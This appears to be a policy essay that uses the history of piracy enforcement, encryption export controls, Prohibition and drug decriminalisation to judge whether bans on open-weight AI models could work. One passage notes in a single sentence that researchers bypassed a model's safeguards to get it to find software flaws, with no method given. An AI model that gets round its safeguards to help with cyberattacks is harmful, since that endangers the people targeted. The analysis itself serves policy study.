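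By the end of 2013 HADOPI had sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second ones, but only 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 first warnings. In 2012 only about 16% of people who used the monitored networks said they had ever received a warning, so most people could have carried on for months after a first warning without getting a second. The low number of second warnings is therefore weak evidence that most people stopped after the first. By 2020 the agency had sent about 13 million warnings and cost about €82 million, and courts had imposed fines of about €87,000. Another regulator, Arcom, took over the work in 2022.

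### Closing Megaupload and kino.to

Copyright owners increasingly targeted the suppliers, partly because suing music fans had made them unpopular. On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site that by some estimates accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Its servers held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of files, many of them pirated films.

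*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) estimates that the closure of Megaupload raised the studios' revenue from digital film sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% across 12 countries over the following 18 weeks. The paper compares countries that had relied on the site to different degrees. In the month before the closure, 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. Digital film sales rose most in countries like Spain, as expected if the closure turned pirates into customers. This pattern did not appear in the same weeks a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

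The effect showed no clear sign of fading in those 18 weeks, but Danaher and Smith had no later data. It was also small relative to Megaupload's audience. The sites had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, and the closure produced at most 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week for the three studios in the study, or about one for every 360 former visitors. Some of the effect came from scaring other suppliers. Within days, the rival sites Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting users download files that other people had uploaded.

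German police closed kino.to, the country's leading site for pirated films, in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses records of every web page visited that year by 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. If its users had not switched to other pirate sites, their piracy would have fallen by about that much, but it fell by only 27%. Total German visits to piracy sites fell by 4.5%, and legal viewing did not clearly rise.

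Users quickly moved to other sites. A rival called movie2k.to had about 10% of the market before the raid and about 55% in the four weeks after it. Then a new site, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20%. Overall piracy began to rise again from the fifth week and was almost back to its old level by the end of the year. The market had also split between several sites, so police would have needed several raids to achieve what one had before. Courts had meanwhile sent kino.to's managers to prison for up to four and a half years.

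Publicity about the closure of kino.to may also have drawn new people to piracy. Germans who had never used the site but read about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from those who read articles that named other sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk. Only about 100 people in the sample fit this description, and people who click on such articles may already have been curious about piracy. Still, a ban on specific AI models would need a public list, and anyone looking for a dangerous model could use it to find the ones the government considered most dangerous.

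Much of the difference between the two closures probably comes from what the sites stored. Megaupload held the films themselves, and closing it broke links all over the web. Kino.to mostly held links to films on other sites, so a competitor could replace it just by listing the same links. A platform like Hugging Face stores the actual files, as Megaupload did, but a banned model would be much easier to replace than Megaupload's collection because it is far smaller. Megaupload's servers could have held almost 18,000 copies of the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One person with a copy of the model and a fast connection could put it back online.

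### Blocking one site, then 53

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites since 2011. The sites stay online, but customers can't reach them by typing in the address. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking with data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. It compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all.

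| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Up at file-sharing sites | Down at file-hosting sites, no fall at file-sharing sites | Down |
| Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round a block | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

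Users went to other sites they already knew when only The Pirate Bay was blocked, but when dozens of sites were blocked together, many people no longer knew where to look, and some turned to services such as Netflix. The increase in legal viewing was modest, at about one additional session every four to six months for each affected person. The researchers followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, and they work in a university programme that the film industry helps to fund. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, later studies found mixed effects on the remaining piracy sites, and nobody had yet tested whether the extra legal viewing lasts.

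Danaher and colleagues think that inconvenience caused the change, not fear. If the blocks had made people expect tougher enforcement, visits to all kinds of piracy site should have fallen. In 2013 they fell only at file-hosting sites, which people had often reached through link sites that were now blocked. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models without arresting users. A government could order internet providers to block unauthorised sources of a banned model, and some people would give up looking. Hughes (2024) reports in *Comparative Online Bad Guys* that courts in dozens of jurisdictions already issue such orders for copyright.

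However, a film pirate comes back for something new every week and meets the obstacle each time, while someone who wants a model has to get past it only once and can then use the file for as long as it remains useful. Some users would return for newer models, but perhaps only a few times a year. An inconvenience that discourages someone who wants to watch a film tonight may also do little to stop someone with weeks to plan a serious crime.

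### What cheap legal streaming changed

Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, not enforcement, drove piracy down. Some of the best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the share of people who pirated music fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while the share who pirated films and television rose from 11% to 18%, even though copyright law covered both. The researchers who collected the figures concluded from survey answers that people were happier with the price and choice of legal music than of legal video. Other research links Spotify's growth to a fall in music piracy. When one supplier removed its programmes from iTunes, piracy of those programmes increased.

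The availability of legal services also helps explain why enforcement worked better in some places than in others. When police closed kino.to in 2011, Germans could not subscribe to Netflix, which arrived there in 2014. Even in late 2014, iTunes offered them 11,600 films, compared with more than 20,000 on kino.to before the raid. British users had been able to get Netflix for almost three years when they lost access to 53 sites in 2014. But Netflix had been in Britain for only four months when The Pirate Bay was blocked, which complicates the comparison between the British blocks. Blocking that one site might have sent more people to legal services if those services had been better established.

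Piracy sites still received about 216 billion visits worldwide in 2024, down from about 229 billion in 2023, according to the tracking company MUSO. Roughly 97 billion of the 2024 visits were to television sites and only 14 billion to music sites. A single subscription gives a listener nearly every popular song, while a viewer may need four or five to follow the popular series. Nobody has directly tested whether streaming or enforcement reduces piracy more, and streaming companies benefit because their free competitors are illegal. But the measured effects of enforcement were mostly small or brief, while the fall in Dutch music piracy lasted for years, so cheap legal music probably did more than enforcement to reduce piracy.

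Most users of a banned model would have a good legal substitute. Anyone can pay to use the best closed models, and people who need to keep their data private could run a permitted open-weight model, such as a somewhat weaker American one if the ban covered Chinese models. They would lose some money or quality, but many would accept that, just as music fans accepted a monthly fee.

A pirate who subscribes to Netflix can watch many of the same films, but legal AI models would not satisfy someone who wanted help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Closed models come with safeguards and supervision, and testers would presumably have found any permitted open-weight model too weak to be dangerous. Good legal models could reduce the number of people breaking the law, perhaps by more than any threat of prison would, but those who still wanted the banned model would include the people the ban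 was meant to stop.

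## US export rules on encryption and on model weights

Under US law in the 1990s, sending strong encryption software abroad without a licence was a crime, though Americans could own and use it freely. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many individuals got around the rule, so anyone abroad who looked for strong encryption could get it. Large companies mostly obeyed, and as a result the products most people used had only weak encryption for years. The government has since applied export law to AI models too, but not to published weights.

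### Software on the weapons list

The US Munitions List names weapons and military equipment that nobody may export without a licence from the State Department. Until the end of 1996 it included most strong encryption software. A wilful violation carried up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised on licence applications. It intercepts foreign communications, so it had an interest in keeping foreign encryption weak.

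The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends mainly on the length of its key. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 the US government agreed with the software industry that companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Three years later the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the encryption on a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using idle ordinary workstations.

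### Phil Zimmermann and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He gave it to friends, one of whom posted it online, and people abroad soon had copies. The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. In January 1996 federal prosecutors closed the case without charging him and gave no reason. To convict him, they would have had to prove that he wilfully exported the program, which would have been difficult because someone else had posted it.

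The investigation put Zimmermann through three years of worry and legal work, but it didn't stop PGP from spreading, and if anything the publicity helped. Many people posted encryption software online in the 1990s, and there is no well-known case of anyone going to prison for it.

The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, but not a floppy disk containing the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) printed in the book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed about 6,000 pages of code from a newer version. Volunteers in Europe legally scanned the pages and rebuilt the program, which took more than 70 people more than 1,000 hours.

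Nobody could export a modern AI model as a printed book. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B would fill about six million pages at 3,000 characters a page. But a developer doesn't need to print the model, because current export rules generally exempt published files as well as books.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and officials told him that he needed a licence. He sued on free-speech grounds in 1995, and an appeals court ruled against the government. The courts never gave a final answer on the constitutional question, because the government relaxed the rules during the litigation and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

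The export rules pushed some encryption development out of American reach without reducing the supply. OpenBSD, a free operating system with strong encryption built in, came from Canada, where its developers could publish without an American licence. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web traffic. It developed into OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites later used. A ban on publishing open-weight models could also push development abroad, but it would displace less, because most of the leading developers are already in China.

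### How the rules loosened

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls at the end of 1996. The government then raised the limits on the strength of exportable encryption in steps.

| From | What companies could export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
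| End of 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build in a way for authorities to recover keys |
| End of 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, without that promise; stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other users |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one review, except to a few embargoed countries |

The January 2000 rules also let people post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was. By then the old limits had little support. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. More than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the rules, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

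### What two surveys counted

Researchers at George Washington University tested that complaint in June 1999 by counting encryption products made outside the United States. They found 805, from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods that the American rules restricted. They judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average. One of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP at the time and stood to gain from looser rules, but anyone could easily check the products.

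Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the survey in 2016, when American officials wanted companies to give police a way into encrypted products. They found 865 products from 55 countries, of which 546, or 63%, came from outside the United States. Germany alone had 112. They concluded that anyone who wanted to avoid an American requirement could easily switch to a foreign product. Their survey is weaker evidence about the export rules, because the government had relaxed them 16 years earlier.

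Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say flatly in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the controls failed, and that the usual lesson is that export controls struggle against software people can copy at almost no cost. The surveys support them on availability, since a foreign government, a criminal or a careful dissident could get strong encryption in 1999 without much trouble. But a count of products doesn't show how many people used them, and most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or email program.

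### Why the mass market stayed weak

Netscape gave American customers a browser with 128-bit keys and offered nearly everyone else a version limited to 40 bits. Lotus, which made the Notes email system, went further to satisfy the government. Its international edition used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could read, so the NSA had to guess only 40 bits instead of the 64 that anyone else would face.

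The export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used, even though Americans were free to use any strength. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product and often sold the weaker one everywhere.

A company like Netscape had much more to fear than an anonymous person posting PGP, because it had a known address, products that anyone could test, and a business that depended on the government's permission to sell abroad. Companies still have reason to be careful. In 2014 Wind River, a software subsidiary of Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for exporting encryption products to several countries without the required licences.

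So the controls gave the NSA most of a decade in which much of the world's ordinary traffic was easy to read. Whether that was a success depends on whom the government wanted to stop. An agency that listens to millions of people benefits when most of them use a weak default. Export-style rules could likewise keep a banned AI model out of office software and popular apps, but the experience with PGP suggests they would do little to stop someone determined to find it.

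### Weak encryption 15 years later

Export-grade encryption remained in web software long after anyone needed it. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. Many servers still accepted the weak export-grade methods in 2015 because nobody had removed them.

In March 2015 researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a weak 512-bit key, which is a different type from the 40-bit keys described above, and a flaw in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same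 key for long periods, so the attacker could go on reading and altering traffic. At the time, about 37% of secure sites with certificates that browsers trusted would accept the weak method, including the NSA's website.

Two months later, a group including some of the same researchers described the Logjam attack. It exploited a flaw in the rules for setting up a connection, so even a correctly written browser could be vulnerable. The weak method relied on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After spending a week on calculations for that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

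A rule that makes developers weaken their models, for example by removing the ability to find software flaws, is a closer parallel than a ban on possessing certain weights. The ban would not leave a flaw of this kind in everybody's browser, but many products, including those that defend networks, could depend on a weakened model for years after the reason for the rule had gone.

### France restricted use at home

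None of the US rules made it illegal to have strong encryption or use it within the country. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give the authorities access, but Congress never passed it.

France did restrict domestic use. For much of the 1990s, people there needed permission from an office under the prime minister to use encryption to keep messages secret. A 1996 law loosened this, and the rules that followed let people use keys of up to 40 bits freely, or longer keys if an approved organisation held a copy. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would change course, saying the law severely restricted encryption in France without helping the authorities fight criminals effectively. The limit rose to 128 bits that March, and a 2004 law removed the remaining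 restrictions on use.

France's rule is closer to a ban on running open-weight models than anything the United States did with encryption. Software companies sold French customers products with encryption weakened or switched off, as the law intended. But anyone could download PGP, and there is no well-known case of France prosecuting a private person just for using it. Nobody seems to have measured how many people broke the law. Encryption was somewhat easier to detect than running a model locally, because encrypted messages crossed a network, where an observer could see that they were unreadable.

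### The exemption for published weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put AI model weights under export control for the first time. The interim final rule applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got the easiest access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

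Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if their training exceeded the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The second exemption meant that foreign developers could affect which American models were controlled, because any closed model overtaken by a new Chinese open-weight model would have become exempt. At the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in late 2026, a new American model would have stayed under control for about three months.

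The exemption follows a general principle in American export law. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the rules leave out published information because controlling what anyone can get would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate. Under the Commerce Department's rules, information counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting a model's weights on an open website usually meets that test and so takes the model out of the export rules.

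The Commerce Department has made exceptions to this principle. In the late 1990s it kept export controls on encryption software even when someone had posted it online, though it did not control printed books. Since 2020 it has controlled certain files for making guns with 3D printers or computer-controlled machine tools, even after publication. It could add a similar exception for weights, although the free-speech objections to licensing publication would apply.

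The Trump administration dropped the January 2025 rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models. The Commerce Department sent a new final rule to the White House for review in February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the department had planned to rescind parts of the old framework and replace it with a simpler one.

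### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to either model.

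Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. The letter's legal basis was doubtful because it cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered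 foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why a court might have disagreed with the government. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights or source code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might have answered that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the executable version of a program as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work out the source code from it. A company sued on 23 June,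 a week before the government lifted the controls.

It's also unclear whether the controls kept anything dangerous out of foreign hands. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Anthropic had a strong interest in making the problem look small, but if it was right about Kimi, a foreigner who lost access to Fable could get the same help elsewhere. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to maintain when similar abilities are available elsewhere.

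In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, defended the export limits on Anthropic's models to Congress as a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

The order took effect at once because a single company ran the models and could switch them off, even for users it had no legal duty to exclude. Ordering Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 after 27 July would have achieved much less, even if Moonshot had wanted to obey.

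### Which chokepoints remain

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still have a role after weights become public, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model when they publish it. This fits the history of encryption, where the government had far more success controlling Netscape than people who posted PGP. Applying the controls to open-weight models therefore requires identifying which steps in making and using them still depend on a company within reach of US law.

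Publication by an American developer is one such step. Before publication, the weights are on the developer's computers, and giving them to a foreign person probably counts as an export. With a new exception to the rule on published information, the Commerce Department could require a licence before a company like Amazon posted a dangerous model. This requirement would not affect Chinese models such as Kimi.

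Chips give the US government some influence over Chinese developers too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption, which people can copy, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can trace, so it recommends moving controls to the hardware. Delaying the next Chinese model would benefit anyone its misuse might harm, but chip controls come too late for models already public.

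Cloud companies are a chokepoint for the largest models, and an American one could refuse to serve a restricted model to foreign customers. To require this, the government would probably need clearer legal authority than it had in June 2026, since its claim that access to a model counts as an export could be challenged. Foreign customers could also use a cloud company in another country.

Export law is difficult to apply at hosting platforms, even though they seem the most obvious place to intervene, because a platform would have to check who each user was and where they lived before allowing a download. Another Just Security essay, on software export bans, warns that such checks would destroy the openness that makes these models useful, and that export controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. An American who downloads Kimi from a server in Virginia and runs it at home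 hasn't exported anything, so prosecutors would need a different law.

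## Alcohol prohibition and penalties for drug possession

Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, banned the alcohol trade but not drinking itself. Many countries' drug laws also punish possession. Prohibition reduced drinking, especially in its first years, probably in large part by making alcohol expensive and hard to find. When governments have removed or restored penalties for drug possession, the number of people facing police action has changed a lot, but frequent users seem to have kept using drugs about as much as before. A ban on possessing AI models could not rely on higher prices, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

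### What Prohibition left legal

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting intoxicating liquor from January 1920. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to enforce it, set maximum penalties of six months in jail and a $1,000 fine for a first offence of making or selling liquor. In 1929 Congress raised the maximums to five years and $10,000.

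Drinking stayed legal during Prohibition. People could keep liquor they had bought before the ban and serve it at home to family and guests, although they might have to prove that they had obtained it lawfully. Possessing any other liquor was an offence, but police generally couldn't get a warrant to search a private home unless someone was selling alcohol there. In 1930 the Supreme Court also held that buying liquor was not a crime under the Act. Someone who drank bootleg whisky at home therefore faced very little legal risk.

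### How far drinking fell

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists estimate consumption from the effects of drinking, such as arrests for drunkenness and deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, found that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then climbed to 60–70% over the next several years and was about the same just after repeal. The average adult had about ten drinks a week in 1916, according to Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*, so these estimates would mean about three drinks a week at first and six or seven later.

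These measures track drinking imperfectly. Heavy drinking usually takes years to cause a death from cirrhosis, so the death rate rises slowly when drinking increases. It responds faster when drinking falls, because the liver partly recovers when people stop. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are as well as on how much people drink. A tally from the 1920s, reproduced in America in Class' *Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws* (2012), shows arrests dropping sharply in 1918 and 1919, when wartime rules restricted alcohol without banning it. Arrests fell a little further in 1920, then rose every year, and by 1927 they were higher than in any earlier year except 1916. Either drinking had recovered more than Miron and Zwiebel estimated, or the police had become less tolerant of drunks.

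Drinking had also begun to fall before the national ban. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared states over time to separate the effect of Prohibition from other changes. It concluded that the national ban cut cirrhosis deaths by about 10–20%, while earlier state bans made very little difference. People in a dry state could often get liquor from a nearby wet one, much as people in a country that bans a model could get it from a foreign website.

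Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. The historian Jack Blocker, however, argues in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* that drinking habits changed drastically and that the effect on consumption lasted long after repeal. According to tax records, consumption in 1935 was about 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per adult, and it did not return to its 1911–15 level until around 1970.

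Part of this disagreement comes from using different starting points. By Boston University's figures, adults drank 2.5 gallons a year from 1900 to 1915 and two gallons in 1916. Consumption in 1935 was about half the 1900–1915 level, but 60% of the 1916 level. People also had less money for alcohol during the Depression, so Prohibition doesn't account for all of the difference. Blocker is probably right that Prohibition changed drinking habits, but the temperance movement had already started changing them.

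Newer research on deaths suggests that Prohibition did both harm and good. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) found that repeal in a city was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents not involving cars, a category that includes accidental poisonings. During Prohibition, bootleggers had sold badly distilled spirits and industrial alcohol that the government had ordered manufacturers to poison. But *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023) found that people born in the 1930s in states where alcohol was legal had 3.3% higher mortality between 1990 and 2004 than those born in dry states. The likely reason is that more of their mothers drank during pregnancy.

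### How much price explains

Fear of punishment can't directly explain much of the fall in drinking, because the penalties fell almost entirely on suppliers. Blocker reports that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, and that the number of legal alcohol retailers fell by 90%. Illegal suppliers took over part of the trade, but they had to hide their stock, bribe officials and risk prison, so they charged more. A British commentary, *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), repeated the complaint that Americans could still get alcohol, but only at "outrageous prices".

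Prices rose most for the bulkiest drinks. In 1932 the economist Clark Warburton estimated that the price of beer had risen much more than that of spirits, and that Americans were drinking about 70% less beer than before the war but slightly more spirits. A lorry full of beer carries far less alcohol than one full of whisky, but the driver runs the same risk.

Higher prices could account for the whole reduction in drinking in the late 1920s. Modern studies typically find that a 10% price rise reduces drinking by around 5%. If the same relationship held for large increases, tripling the price would cut drinking by about 42%, slightly more than the 30–40% that Miron and Zwiebel's figures imply for those years.

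Miron doubts that the price rose so much, since illegal sellers paid no alcohol tax and could evade the law cheaply. He says existing data give this explanation some support. He also suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about price, or that alcohol may have become more appealing because it was forbidden. Reliable prices for illegal goods are scarce, so nobody can say precisely how much of the effect came from price, inconvenience or changing attitudes, but very little of it can have come from drinkers' fear of jail.

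### Drug users and the chance of arrest

According to United Nations figures in *Community supervision during Oregon’s partial decriminalization Measure 110*, drug use or possession is a crime in 40% of the 94 countries with data. Police there can arrest buyers as well as dealers, and do so fairly often. OPB's *A Portland State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts* (2024) reports that Oregon police made nearly 23,130 arrests for possession in 2016, equal to 7% of the roughly 327,160 people in the state with a drug addiction.

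A typical user's annual chance of arrest was lower, because police arrest some people several times and the figure of 327,160 excludes casual users. If everyone with an addiction used drugs daily, police made about one arrest for every 5,200 days of use. Even so, a risk of several per cent a year is far higher than the one-in-3,750 chance that an American music sharer would be sued.

### Portugal and British Columbia

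In July 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of up to about ten days' supply of drugs as a crime. Police still send people they catch to a commission, which can fine them or steer them towards treatment. The Government of British Columbia's *Decriminalization Data Report to Health Canada* (2026) cites evidence that drug deaths and new HIV infections in Portugal fell significantly over the next five years. Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens found that slightly more adults reported using drugs, but Spain and Italy saw similar trends.

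Portugal expanded treatment when it removed the criminal penalty for drug possession, so its results don't show the effect of removing the penalty alone. It also kept some deterrence, because anyone caught with heroin still had to explain it to an official.

The Canadian province of British Columbia removed more of the penalty and did less to replace it. Under a trial that began on 31 January 2023, adults could carry up to 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or MDMA without arrest or confiscation. After complaints about public drug use, the government made possession illegal again in most public places in May 2024 but left it legal at home. The trial ended on 31 January 2026.

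*B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026) gives figures from a Canadian Medical Association Journal study that compared British Columbia with the rest of Canada. The table converts the counts into monthly averages. It also gives a rough annual chance of a drug user appearing in a police report, assuming 225,000 users, an estimate that a provincial coroner's panel used in 2023.

| | August 2020 to January 2023 | Full trial, to April 2024 | Public possession illegal, to March 2025 |
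|---|---|---|---|
| Possession incidents recorded by police, per month | 625 | 188 | 306 |
| Annual chance per user, roughly | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Drug deaths per month, per 100,000 people aged 12 and over | 4.05 | 4.27 | 3.37 |

Possession incidents were already falling before the trial, so the researchers attributed only part of the drop to it. Measured against the earlier trend, incidents fell 39%, then rose 68% after May 2024. Drug deaths in British Columbia followed much the same course as in Ontario and Alberta, which had not changed their laws, and kept falling after British Columbia restored penalties for public possession. The Canadian Press' *B.C. drug deaths hit lowest level since before pandemic* (2026) reported 109 deaths in May 2026, down 55% from December 2023.

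Other Canadian evidence is mixed. Global News reported on a study in JAMA Health Forum that linked decriminalisation to more hospital admissions for opioid overdoses, but an earlier study described by Bruyère, a health organisation in Ottawa, found no significant change in admissions or deaths. Police records may also overstate the fall in drug seizures, because some officers may have confiscated drugs without recording it. Northern Beat's *As it ends* reports that recorded seizures of less than 2.5 grams fell by 96% over the first nine months. However, drug users in Vancouver told researchers that police had taken their drugs more often in the first year, according to Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026).

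Counts of deaths and arrests don't show whether more people took drugs. For *Stable patterns, shifting risks*, Ali, Mende-Gibson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 75 people in British Columbia who used illegal drugs at least three times a week. Participants reported little or no change in how much they used when the penalties were lifted or when some were restored. Dependence and routine mattered more to them than the law. They felt less shame and fear during the full trial, but after May 2024 many went back to using drugs in hidden places, where nobody can help if they overdose. The interviews didn't cover people who use drugs occasionally or were thinking of starting, who are the most likely to respond to a threat of punishment.

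### The dispute over Oregon's overdose deaths

In November 2020, Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 fine from February 2021. Overdose deaths rose by about half in 2021. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, punishable by up to 180 days in jail from 1 September, according to Portland State University's *With drug possession re-criminalization looming, PSU researchers study impacts of Measure 110* (2024).

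Economists and health researchers disagree about whether the measure caused those deaths. Most of them use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other states whose deaths closely followed Oregon's before 2021. The estimated effect of the measure is the gap between Oregon's deaths and those of the mix after that point. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, used this method and found 181 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues used a similar method on slightly more data and found no significant change.

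Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, complicates the comparison. It spread across the United States from east to west over several years. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured its spread by the share of drug samples sent to police laboratories that contained it. In Oregon, that share jumped in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. The paper's model showed a large increase in deaths, equivalent to about 310 over two years, before adjusting for fentanyl. The increase disappeared after the adjustment, though the margin of error ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more.

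Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, dispute that adjustment. Suppose a police laboratory receives 100 samples, 40 of them fentanyl. If police stop arresting people for possession, the laboratory might receive the same 40 fentanyl samples but only 30 of other drugs. Fentanyl's share then rises from 40% to 57% even though there is no more of it on the streets, and the adjustment wrongly attributes to fentanyl deaths that decriminalisation may have caused. Using other measures of fentanyl and data up to 2023, Hall and colleagues estimate 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon. They also find 1,895 in Washington State, where a court struck down the possession law in February 2021.

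The City Journal opinion piece *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* adds that the economists found no similar rise in California, Nevada or Idaho. It also says decriminalisation may have helped fentanyl spread, in which case adjusting for fentanyl would hide part of the harm.

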